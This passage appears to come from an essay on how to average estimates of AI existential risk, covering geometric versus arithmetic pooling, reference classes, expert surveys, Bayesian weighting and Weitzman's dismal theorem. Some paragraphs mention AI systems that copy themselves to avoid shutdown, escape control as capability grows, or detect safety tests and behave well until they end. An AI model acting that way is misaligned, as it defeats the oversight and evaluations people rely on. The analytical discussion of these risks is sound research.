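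Another argument for the geometric mean is that it takes more account of the information in extreme estimates. Suppose an outsider puts some risk at 10% and an insider puts it at 0.1%. If the insider had said 0.01%, a listener ought to be more reassured. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, while the geometric mean falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. This argument assumes that an extreme number reflects a lot of evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay against geometric pooling, disputes that assumption with an example in which two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, and the other gives a 10% chance to one particular sequence. The second expert has the surprising information, even though the first gave that sequence a more extreme probability.

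The geometric mean is the only kind of pooling that gives a group the same answer whether it pools its opinions before or after learning new evidence. For example, if the evidence doubles every member's odds, the pooled odds also double, because the weights add up to 1. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, including a shared prior, geometric pooling also gives the same answer as treating other people's opinions as evidence and updating on them by Bayes' rule. Under those assumptions, arithmetic pooling can do this only in trivial cases.

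An arithmetic mean with fixed weights fails this test, but the weights in a mixture are not fixed. Evidence about AI bears on which component is right as well as on the risk within each, so Bayes' rule updates both the weights *w* and the risks. The updated weights and risks give the same mean as updating the overall probability directly. The argument is therefore a good one against using an arithmetic mean to pool the opinions of colleagues whose weights stay the same, but it is weak against a mixture of rival theories.

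Geometric pooling also has disadvantages. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers three events of which exactly one must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three add up to 97.5%. One can scale them up to 100%, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third, with no scaling needed. The essay also notes that an unreliable source can pull an average of log odds down without limit, because log odds have no lower bound, while a probability can't fall below zero.

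The difference between the arithmetic and geometric means is clearest in decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and a second at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities and about 5 under the geometric mean. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the gamble is not worth taking under the geometric mean even for a prize of 500,000, although the first expert, who may well be right, still gives it a 10% chance. The same reasoning applies when the prize is avoiding a catastrophe.

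The critic who devised that example did not conclude that the arithmetic mean is always correct. If the same two experts give 10% and 0.1% as the yearly chance that an institution will fail, the arithmetic mean of 5.05% implies that it will last about 20 years on average. But if one of them is right, its expected life is the average of 10 and 1,000 years, or 505 years. The safe procedure is to calculate the quantity of interest under each estimate and then average the results. For expected harm, this gives the same answer as using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

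Leading defenders of geometric pooling recommend it as the default for combining people's all-things-considered forecasts, but they recommend the arithmetic mean for combining models that start from mutually exclusive assumptions. "AI is another invention" and "AI is a new species" are mutually exclusive assumptions, so the arithmetic mean applies under this advice.

### The same gap in historical reference classes

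Freitas-Groff's 2023 collection of reference classes gives both means for each class, and the gap between them can be enormous. These are estimates of the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years:

| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
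| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| All classes together | | 3.75% | 0.0322% |

The species class contains many calculations of roughly the same thing. The highest is the share of large-animal genera that died out soon after humans arrived, 67%. Others divide the human figures by the number of living great ape or primate species, and dividing by 450 primate species reduces 50% to 0.11%. Freitas-Groff also looked at birds on islands where people had introduced mammals. Introduced plant-eaters added nothing to the birds' risk, which gives an estimate of zero. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces it with the next lowest estimate. The estimates span several powers of ten, and their arithmetic mean is 13 times their geometric mean. For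 earlier inventions, where the estimates differ only tenfold, the ratio is 1.4.

Freitas-Groff says the weights are subjective. Estimates start with equal weights, those that largely repeat one another are given less, and intuition guides the other adjustments. Across the classes, the species class gets the most weight, followed by known extinction threats. As a result, the combined arithmetic mean is more than a hundred times the geometric mean, because the species class raises the arithmetic mean and the tiny chances of asteroids and exploding stars lower the geometric mean. The summary of the work gives a mean of "~0.03%-4%", a range that comes almost entirely from the choice of average. The table also has errors. For deaths caused by existing AI systems, for example, the geometric mean is 0.139%, higher than the largest estimate in the class, 0.104%. The combined row includes that figure,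 so it is less reliable than the rows for species and known threats.

### Surveys

Surveys also show a gap between the mean and the median, because a few high answers raise the mean. Among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, the mean of 16.2% was more than three times the median. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The gap nearly disappears when answers are close together or spread evenly around the middle. The language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 50% and a mean of 50.5% for a self-selected audience at Harvard before the event.

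One answer can largely determine the mean of a survey. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk that included 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, and the highest answer was 10%. That answer alone brings the mean to at least 0.125%, over a thousand times the median. The forecaster who gave it may have noticed something the others missed or may have misread the question. In either case, the mean gives the answer full weight, while the median isn't affected by how high it is.

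Perhaps for this reason, the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians. Hadshar, writing with the institute about the tournament, gives the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 2.13%, against 12% for the domain experts. For extinction, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid by 2030. For a much less severe event, one caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the superforecasters' median was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%.

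The slow and rapid forecasts are risks conditional on mutually exclusive scenarios. If those were the only two scenarios and were equally likely, an expert whose forecasts matched both medians should put the overall risk at 6%, the arithmetic mean of the two. Using the geometric mean here would be an error, even for someone who prefers it for combining different people's forecasts.

How to combine the experts' estimates is less clear, since it depends on whether they are noisy measurements of the same quantity or products of rival theories. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off, and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives, including self-preservation. The least worried experts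 also tended to know the least about safety research. Only about a tenth of the experts Field contacted replied, so the split may look different across the whole profession. Still, estimates that follow from opposite assumptions about what AI is look more like components of a mixture than repeated measurements.

If so, one has to decide how much weight each camp deserves, and past accuracy is little help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and domain experts on 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well.

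### Which average answers which question

Someone who is unsure which of several views is right needs the arithmetic mean to set betting odds or calculate expected harm. In the running example the mean is 2.6%, and tail dominance still holds. The median, 0.1%, shows what the world is probably like, and there is a 95% chance of living in a low-risk world. Froolow's claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3% is also about what the world is probably like, so a mean of 10% or 15% does not contradict it. The claim does depend on the survey answers and on how the model divides up the uncertainty, as the urn example shows.

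The geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for combining the considered forecasts of several people who have looked at much the same evidence, but no average is right in every case. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, find independent evidence against the claim, and each arrive at 25%. Someone who knows this should combine the evidence and go down to 10%, which is lower than either expert's forecast.

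The commenter's two-stage procedure combines these uses, but it doesn't end the dispute, because someone still has to choose a weight. If three advisers accept the conditional risks of the running example but put the pessimistic view's chance of being right at 0.5%, 5% and 35%, pooling their estimates geometrically gives a weight of about 5% and an overall risk of 2.6%. Pooling them arithmetically gives 13.5% and 6.8%. The lower risk seems better if the advisers are colleagues weighing the same arguments, and the higher one seems better if each has a different theory of where such a weight should come from.

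## Where the weight on the pessimistic class comes from

The mean risk in the running example is 2.6% only because the pessimistic view has a weight of 5%. At 1% the mean would be 0.6%, and at one in a million it would be 0.1%, essentially the benign view's own figure. An intelligent person could assign any of these weights to a theory that sounds far-fetched but is hard to refute, so the choice needs a reason.

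### One credible model

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued in October 2025, in a defense of longtermism, that the reason for giving weight to a high-stakes possibility need not be very strong. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do. Much of the case for it relies on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. If the risk stayed high, preventing one disaster would only postpone extinction until the next. Critics think the hypothesis is probably false. Chappell answers that this isn't enough to dismiss it, because if a model with enormous stakes deserves even 1% credence, the expected stakes are enormous, whatever the other 99% implies. He allows an exception when a rival possibility of similar size and credibility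 points the other way and cancels the first.

Suppose that preventing a disaster is worth 1 on an ordinary model and a million on the high-stakes one. With weights of 99% and 1%, the expected value is about 10,000. Raising the ordinary model's weight to 99.9% lowers this to about 1,000, which is still a thousand times the ordinary model's value.

Chappell draws partly on Ord and colleagues, who supported their point about flawed safety reports with evidence of how often careful work goes wrong. Journals had retracted about 6 per 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model put the rate at between 1 and 10 per 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retraction catches only glaring faults, so this is a lower bound on serious error. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of cases, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature*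 and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws.

Physicists make such mistakes too. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out the decay of one of the particles involved. A safety analysis for an American particle collider used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The same gap affects the benign reference class for AI, since people can only count inventions that humanity survived.

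These error rates make it hard to defend a one-in-a-million chance that the benign view of AI is wrong, since the case for that view is much looser than a physics calculation. But *w* also depends on how likely the pessimistic view is to be right if the benign view is wrong, which retraction rates can't help us estimate. If there is a 10% chance that the benign view is wrong, and the pessimistic view is right in half of those cases, *w* is 5%. If the pessimistic view is right in only one in a hundred of those cases, *w* is 0.1%, which is below the 0.2% threshold at which that view starts to account for most of the expected harm.

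### Thorstad's reply

David Thorstad, the philosopher whose work on the time of perils Chappell had criticised, thinks the 1% is unsupported. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad 2025) describes a way of arguing in which someone answers an objection to an implausible claim by giving the claim a probability too large to ignore, without adding evidence for it.

One problem is that anyone can invent high-stakes claims. Pascal's wager recommends belief in God because the reward might be infinite, but a god might equally punish believers. Thorstad offers the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The sensible response is to argue that it is implausible, rather than to invent a cheerful counterpart to balance it, and he wants claims about the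 time of perils to be tested the same way.

Thorstad also points out that most bold claims about the future must have very low probabilities, because they exclude one another. At most a hundred mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a probability of 1% each. The time of perils hypothesis, in the form that supports the largest estimates, combines several bold claims. It says that existential risk is perhaps 10% to 20% this century, that it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer. He sees no obvious reason to put the probability of this combination near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

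Finally, the appeal to "at least 1%" gets weaker each time it is repeated. Thorstad accepts that it may work once, but longtermists also use it to defend huge future populations and to answer doubts about their ethics and their decision theory. Three independent claims at 1% each have a joint probability of one in a million, and twelve have a joint probability of 10⁻²⁴. Multiplied by 10⁻²⁴, a possible future of 10³⁰ people adds only a million people in expectation.

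Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said his percentages were illustrations for readers who roughly share his priors, and he had not tried to persuade anyone who thinks the probability negligible. He was objecting that Thorstad's earlier paper treated "inconclusive" arguments for the time of perils as enough reason to rule it out. He also finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter gave a good reason for this, which is that people want humanity to survive and will keep working towards it, while nobody wants endless carols. On the burden of proof, Chappell thinks neither side can treat its own prior as the default.

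Chappell is right about the logic, but as Thorstad points out, it doesn't help us choose between 1% and 10⁻¹⁵, which is what they disagree about.

### What carries over to AI

The two philosophers are arguing about how much the long-term future is worth, so only part of their dispute applies to reference classes for AI. Chappell's logical point does apply, because showing that the pessimistic view is probably wrong doesn't show that it can be ignored. But the sceptic has less to prove here. In the running example, the pessimistic risk is only 500 times the benign one, so the pessimistic view stops dominating once its weight falls below about 1 in 500. A sceptic about longtermism may have to argue for a correspondingly smaller probability, because estimates of the future's value can differ by a factor of 10²⁰ or more.

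Inventing a second story about how AI could cause a catastrophe takes some weight from the other views, but it can't cancel the first story, because the risk of catastrophe can't be negative under any view. Risks can offset each other only when someone compares actions. For example, delaying AI might make a catastrophe caused by AI less likely but leave humanity exposed to a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

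Thorstad's objection to long conjunctions has less force against the pessimistic view of AI, because that view doesn't require the risk to stay low for a million years. It does require several things to be true at once, such as that AI systems will have goals of their own and that people will fail to stop them. But in the survey that Froolow used, the average probability given for each of six such conditions was between 57% and 97%, far above 1%. Someone who also relies on a vast future population to set the size of the harm would have to justify that assumption separately.

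His demand for evidence is harder to meet. The extinctions that followed the arrival of humans are real evidence, and no one could offer any for the time of carols. But they mostly bear on *q*, the risk if AI is like a more capable species. They are hardly evidence about *w*, which measures whether AI will be like one.

### A weight made out of ignorance

Another way to get a weight is to assign probabilities while admitting to knowing nothing, as titotal's cosmologist did to arrive at a 1 in 230 chance that someone will switch off our simulated universe.

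The answer has little to do with simulations. Spreading weight evenly over powers of ten gives each probability *x* a density of *k*/*x*, from the lowest value *a* up to 1. For the weights to add up to 1, *k* must be 1/ln(1/*a*). The mean is the integral of *x* × *k*/*x*, which is *k* × (1 − *a*), or practically 1/ln(1/*a*). With a lowest value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the logarithm is about 230, so the mean is about 1 in 230. With a lowest value of one in ten billion, the logarithm is about 23 and the mean about 1 in 23. To get the mean down to one in a million, he would have to extend his ranges to about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁰⁰⁰, and nobody has an opinion about whether a probability could be that small.

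One commenter objected that statisticians have a different standard prior for an unknown rate, the same Beta(½, ½) that Freitas-Groff starts from, which has a mean of 50%. Total ignorance can therefore give 0.43%, 4.3% or 50%, depending on how someone expresses it. The commenter thought the real difficulty was how to weigh a clever argument for the simulation. Most things that could be true are not, so the starting probability should be very low, and the argument should raise it. But statistics has no rule for how far to raise it, because an argument is not a set of observations. Other commenters sided with the journalist who published the figure, and suspected that the cosmologist never believed the 1% he had assigned to the range above 10%.

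He could also have declined to give a single number. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* recounts an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. These objects don't indicate how likely the next one is to be toothpaste, and many philosophers would answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%. For AI, a range of 0.1% to 10% for *w* would put the mean between 0.15% and 5.1%, and the pessimistic share between 33% and 98%. Giving this range seems more honest than giving 5%, but it leaves open whether the pessimistic view dominates.

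Titotal's main objection is that the method favours dangers that nobody can disprove. Astronomers have good evidence about asteroids, and the chance of a dinosaur-killing impact this century is roughly one in a million. Nobody has hard evidence that anyone is running our universe, yet the cosmologist's figure is over 4,000 times higher.

### Risks that stay hard to analyse

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, argues that this pattern is predictable and can still be rational. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he considers dangers that sound plausible on first hearing and that serious people take seriously. Someone might start out thinking there is about a 10% chance that such a danger is a major threat to human survival, which leaves about a 90% chance that a clear analysis would make them less worried. One of his examples is overpopulation. An estimate of around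 10% might have been reasonable in the 1960s and 70s, but it is now clear that overpopulation was not a major threat to human survival.

Some dangers are much easier to analyse than others. Climate scientists have validated models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts. People who study misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, have abstract arguments, loose analogies and observations of systems that may be very unlike later ones. Estimates for the well-understood dangers therefore tend to fall, while the estimate for AI stays near its starting point. Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays out. If only one has a model number to look up, the owner will most likely rule that one out and keep playing the other.

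On this account, the estimate for AI is probably too high, in that a better-informed person would probably give a lower one. It is not biased, because there is still a 10% chance of bad news. The account also depends on the list of dangers being short. If five dangers can be analysed, each starting at 10%, there is a 59% chance that all five turn out harmless and the obscure one is left looking worst. With twenty, the chance is only 12%, and people would probably be worrying about a danger they had confirmed.

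Garfinkel calls his 10% a bit arbitrary, and for most proposed dangers, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, he would start below 1%. One commenter estimated that the starting figure should be at most about 2%, by supposing that 99% of the things that at first seem like a possible threat later look only 1% likely to be one, and the remaining 1% turn out to be certain. Another commenter would start at around 50% for any technology more powerful than humans. Little has happened to change either commenter's mind, so their estimates are likely to remain very different.

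### No suitable class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not act on such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. Past frequencies work well for coins and well enough for car accidents, where the choice of dataset might change the estimate by 20%. They work less well for political events, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they fail for extinction by AI, because the fate of other species is no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

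A reliable theory could take the place of a reference class. For asteroids, researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of nothing comparable for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster gave probabilities of extinction from AI that differed at least a hundredfold.

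Track records can't show whose judgement to trust on this. One thought experiment compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. Someone who habitually gives 1% to any theory they can't refute could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten thousand without anyone finding out. This is a serious problem for any weight of "at least 1%".

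Expert opinion also gives the pessimistic class some weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists guesses from about 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks) to almost 100% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). Field cites a survey in which roughly 40% of AI experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Someone who divided that share by ten would still get a *w* of 4%. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to take up AI research, which would make such surveys overstate the risk. Field found that the least worried experts know the least about safety research, which suggests an error in the other direction. It is unclear which error is larger.

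One reply is that forecasters do well on some events with no obvious reference class. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still running articles that said it would not happen. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for politics, so the example doesn't show that it works for extinction.

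A better reply is that rejecting the numbers does not remove the need for a judgement. The paper's position is that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. That is a claim about probabilities, and one reader asked how the writers could be confident of it if forecasts are so unreliable. A government that leaves the pessimistic view out of its plans is in effect using a very small *w*. The lack of a reference class is a reason to be very unsure about *w*, and it gives no more support to one in a million than to 5%. The paper's advice to choose policies that help across a range of estimates seems sensible as long as the range includes the high ones.

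### How evidence moves the weight

Bayes' rule determines how evidence should change any starting weight. The new odds on the pessimistic view are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on the pessimistic view than on the benign one. A weight of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence three times as likely on the pessimistic view raises the odds to 3 to 19, so *w* rises to 13.6% and the mean from 2.6% to 6.9%. Evidence three times as likely on the benign view lowers *w* from 5% to 1.7% and the mean to about 1%.

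| Evidence | Weight on the pessimistic view | Mixture mean |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent pieces, each three times likelier on the benign view | 0.19% | 0.2% |
| One such piece | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| None | 5% | 2.6% |
| One piece three times likelier on the pessimistic view | 13.6% | 6.9% |
| Three independent pieces of that kind | 59% | 29% |

Three moderately reassuring facts are therefore enough to end tail dominance in this example. Someone who starts at one in a million would need about ten independent facts of the alarming kind to reach 5%.

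The average of the possible weights after new evidence, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the weight before it. Suppose *w* is 5%, and a test would find dangerous behaviour 60% of the time if the pessimistic view is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The test has a 22% chance of finding such behaviour, which would raise *w* to 13.6%, and a 78% chance of finding none, which would lower *w* to 2.6%. The weight will probably fall, as Garfinkel expects, but its average is still 5%.

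Evidence that separates the two views is hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its sceptical and worried groups for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar AI testing organisation would find systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The institute expected that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Progress in AI capabilities was a weak test, probably because the groups largely agreed about where it was heading. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

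The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level. The experts, who were also more worried about AI, had given this outcome 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters had. But this doesn't justify multiplying someone's odds on the pessimistic view by 3.7, because the question was about how fast AI improves, not whether it is dangerous. Across all the resolved questions, accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

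### Why a quiet record counts for little

No AI system has caused a permanent catastrophe. How strongly this supports the benign view depends on when the pessimistic view implies that trouble should start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any goal that an agent pursues for its consequences leads to catastrophe, provided the agent is capable enough. Below that level, limits on capability can avert the catastrophe and even make the agent useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the danger as a hazard, the chance each month that catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. In its model, the hazard rises with capability because stronger systems are better able to escape control.

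Suppose instead that the hazard had been 0.01 a month for the past four years. The chance of surviving them would have been about 62%, and surviving would lower *w* from 5% to 3.2%. If the hazard from those years' systems was a hundred times smaller, survival was almost certain on either view, and *w* stays almost exactly 5%.

Survival also lowers *q*, because some of the danger that the pessimist foresaw has passed. In the running example the pessimist expects a 50% chance of catastrophe this century, and the effect of a quiet record depends on how much of that 50% should have fallen in the years so far:

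| Chance of a catastrophe by now, on the pessimistic view | New weight | Remaining risk on that view | Mixture mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95% | 49.5% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.1% |

Most pessimists would put themselves in the top row. A sceptic may fairly complain that this protects their view from refutation, since they can always take another quiet year to mean that the threshold is still ahead. The view can still be tested if dangerous systems should show warning signs before they can do lasting damage. Both sides can then look for those signs, provided they agree beforehand on what would count.

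Safety tests are one possible source of evidence for setting *w*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strong the evidence from a clean result is. Suppose a tester gives a model 520 harmful prompts to learn whether it produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts or once in two thousand. A test with no harmful output is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. If the higher rate stood for the pessimistic view, this result would lower *w* from 5% to 3.9%. If the rates were one in a hundred and one in two hundred, the same result would lower *w* to 0.4%. If they were one in a hundred thousand and one in two hundred thousand, a clean test would hardly change *w*, while a single harmful output would nearly double the odds of the pessimistic view. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with this standard and found them adequate for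 common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The two rates only loosely represent the two views of AI. If the pessimistic view implies danger only above some capability, then a weaker model has the same rate of harm on both views, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of clean prompts would change *w*. Kaur argues more generally that a test is informative only to the extent that its results differ between safe and dangerous systems. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled attack elicits harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attack would lower *w* from 5% to 0.6%, and two independent failures would lower it to less than 0.1%. Pessimists can accept this calculation and still doubt the 90%, because a model capable enough to be dangerous may detect the test and behave well until it is over.

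## When the size of the harm is also uncertain

As the example of the recoverable collapse showed, the pessimistic view needs less weight to dominate if its catastrophe would be worse. If it would be *R* times worse than the benign view's, the odds formula for the pessimistic share *s*, now a share of expected harm, gains a third factor:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = [*w* / (1 − *w*)] × [*q* / *b*] × *R*

If a person gives the pessimistic view a weight *w* of one in a million and keeps the running example's risks of 50% and 0.1%, that view accounts for 0.05% of the expected harm when the harms are equal. Its share rises to 33% if its catastrophe is a thousand times worse, and to 99.8% if it is a million times worse. As *R* grows without limit, the share approaches 100% for any weight above zero. With a large enough *R*, the pessimistic view would dominate whether *w* is 1% or one in a million, although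 the total expected harm would be about ten thousand times larger at 1%.

A fat-tailed distribution can produce this effect even if nobody names a huge number. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) compares a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a fat-tailed one. An outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.13% under the first and 1.5% under the second. Fat tails also make the worst case so far a poor guide to the worst case to come, because a new record can exceed the old one by a wide margin. Sprinters usually beat the 100-metre record by a small margin, but Hurricane Katrina did 10% more damage than the next most destructive American hurricane since 1980, which did 44% more than the one after that.

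### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument of this kind concerns climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit to people living about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how rich those people will be. Economists often assume that an extra unit is worth *C*^(−η) to someone whose consumption is *C*, where today's level is 1 and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, the unit is worth four times as much at half of today's consumption and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth of it. The amount worth giving up is the average of this value over all possible futures, after any discount for time.

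Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a known spread *σ*. The average is then e^(2*σ*²) if η is 2. This is finite for every spread, but it rises extremely fast as the spread widens. Someone who doesn't know the spread has to average over its possible values, and each value is a component of a mixture:

| Spread | Weight | Value of the extra unit at that spread | Contribution to the average |
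|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 99% | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1% | about 3,000 | 30 |
| 3 | one in a million | 66 million | 66 |
| 4 | one in a billion | 79 trillion | 79,000 |

The least probable row supplies nearly everything, and a fifth row would dwarf it.

Weitzman treats the spread as continuous, so his mixture has infinitely many components. He gives a spread of *σ* a starting weight proportional to *σ*^(−*k*), where a larger *k* expresses more confidence that the spread is small. Each observation then multiplies the weight on very large spreads by roughly 1/*σ*, so after *n* observations the weight falls off as *σ*^(−(*n*+*k*)). This is too slow to offset the growth of e^(2*σ*²). Averaging over the spread turns the thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of a very large loss falls as a power of its size (on the logarithmic scale) while the value of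 an extra unit rises exponentially. More data makes the tail thinner, but the average has no finite value for any finite number of observations.

Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor on consumption, below which people die. He derives the floor from the value of a statistical life, λ, which is 100 if people would pay 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. His dismal theorem is that the average grows without limit as λ does, so the floor makes the answer finite but also largely determines it. With λ at 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, he finds that society should pay about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. In his model, with η at 2, the share is *p*λ/(1 + *p*λ), where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, so a λ of 100 would give 33% and a λ of 10,000 would give 98%. Weitzman thinks λ is about 100 for one person and probably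 much higher for a whole civilisation, but he doesn't claim to know the figure for a civilisation.

### Nordhaus's objections

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance. Its example is a building code that keeps houses 100 metres from a fault line because planners considered only earthquakes likely to happen at least once a century. If planners then consider rarer and rarer earthquakes, the best distance may rise and then settle. In that case, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance, the tail matters but a best distance still exists. If the best distance instead keeps rising without settling, to 200 metres, 400 metres, 1,000 metres and beyond, the dominance is strong and no best policy exists.

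Nordhaus thinks Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions to reach the second case. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of impact were only 10⁻²⁰. He finds this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Another assumption is that the uncertain quantity has no upper limit. Nordhaus estimates from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and a limit like that rules out the infinite result. He also points out that Weitzman's model contains no policy. Even if an asteroid posed an unbounded expected loss, the worst impacts would not affect what to do if nothing could stop them.

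Nordhaus bases his last objection on falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of these periods, and the distribution of falls had a fat tail. By his calculation, though, a tail of that shape would make the expected value infinite only if η were 4 or more, and Weitzman uses 2. This is good evidence about wars, commodity crashes and revolutions, but much weaker evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once, because a country in ruins after 1950 could still trade with the others and receive aid from them.

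### Which objections survive

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the criticisms and thinks that most of them defeat only the original version of the theorem. The complaint about policy is correct if people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, because a modest guaranteed sum would keep everyone's consumption above zero. No climate policy offers such a guarantee. When Millner lets spending reduce the risk without removing it, the infinite result can return, and it does if η is above 1.5 under a common formula for climate damage and a fat-tailed estimate of warming.

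The objections to fat tails are also weaker than they look. Millner accepts that Weitzman's way of expressing ignorance is only one of several, that another respectable method gives a thin tail, and that physics may limit how warm the planet can get by any given date. But the standard damage formulas leave people with something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If there is any chance of reaching a temperature at which consumption falls to zero, expected welfare is minus infinity for η of 1 or more. Conte and Kelly found no study that had tested whether the estimated distributions of warming have fat tails, and no evidence against fat tails.

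The objection to the utility function does survive. Millner replaces Weitzman's formula with one in which zero consumption is very bad but finitely so, and the expected value becomes finite even with a fat tail. A single parameter sets how bad zero is. Moving it from 0.001 to 1 cuts the sacrifice worth making by a factor of about 10⁸, and moving it further makes little difference. So the theorem leaves a question about values, namely how bad a society thinks total ruin would be. (Bounded utility also makes the ranking of policies insensitive to tiny enough probabilities, which is why some philosophers use it against fanaticism.)

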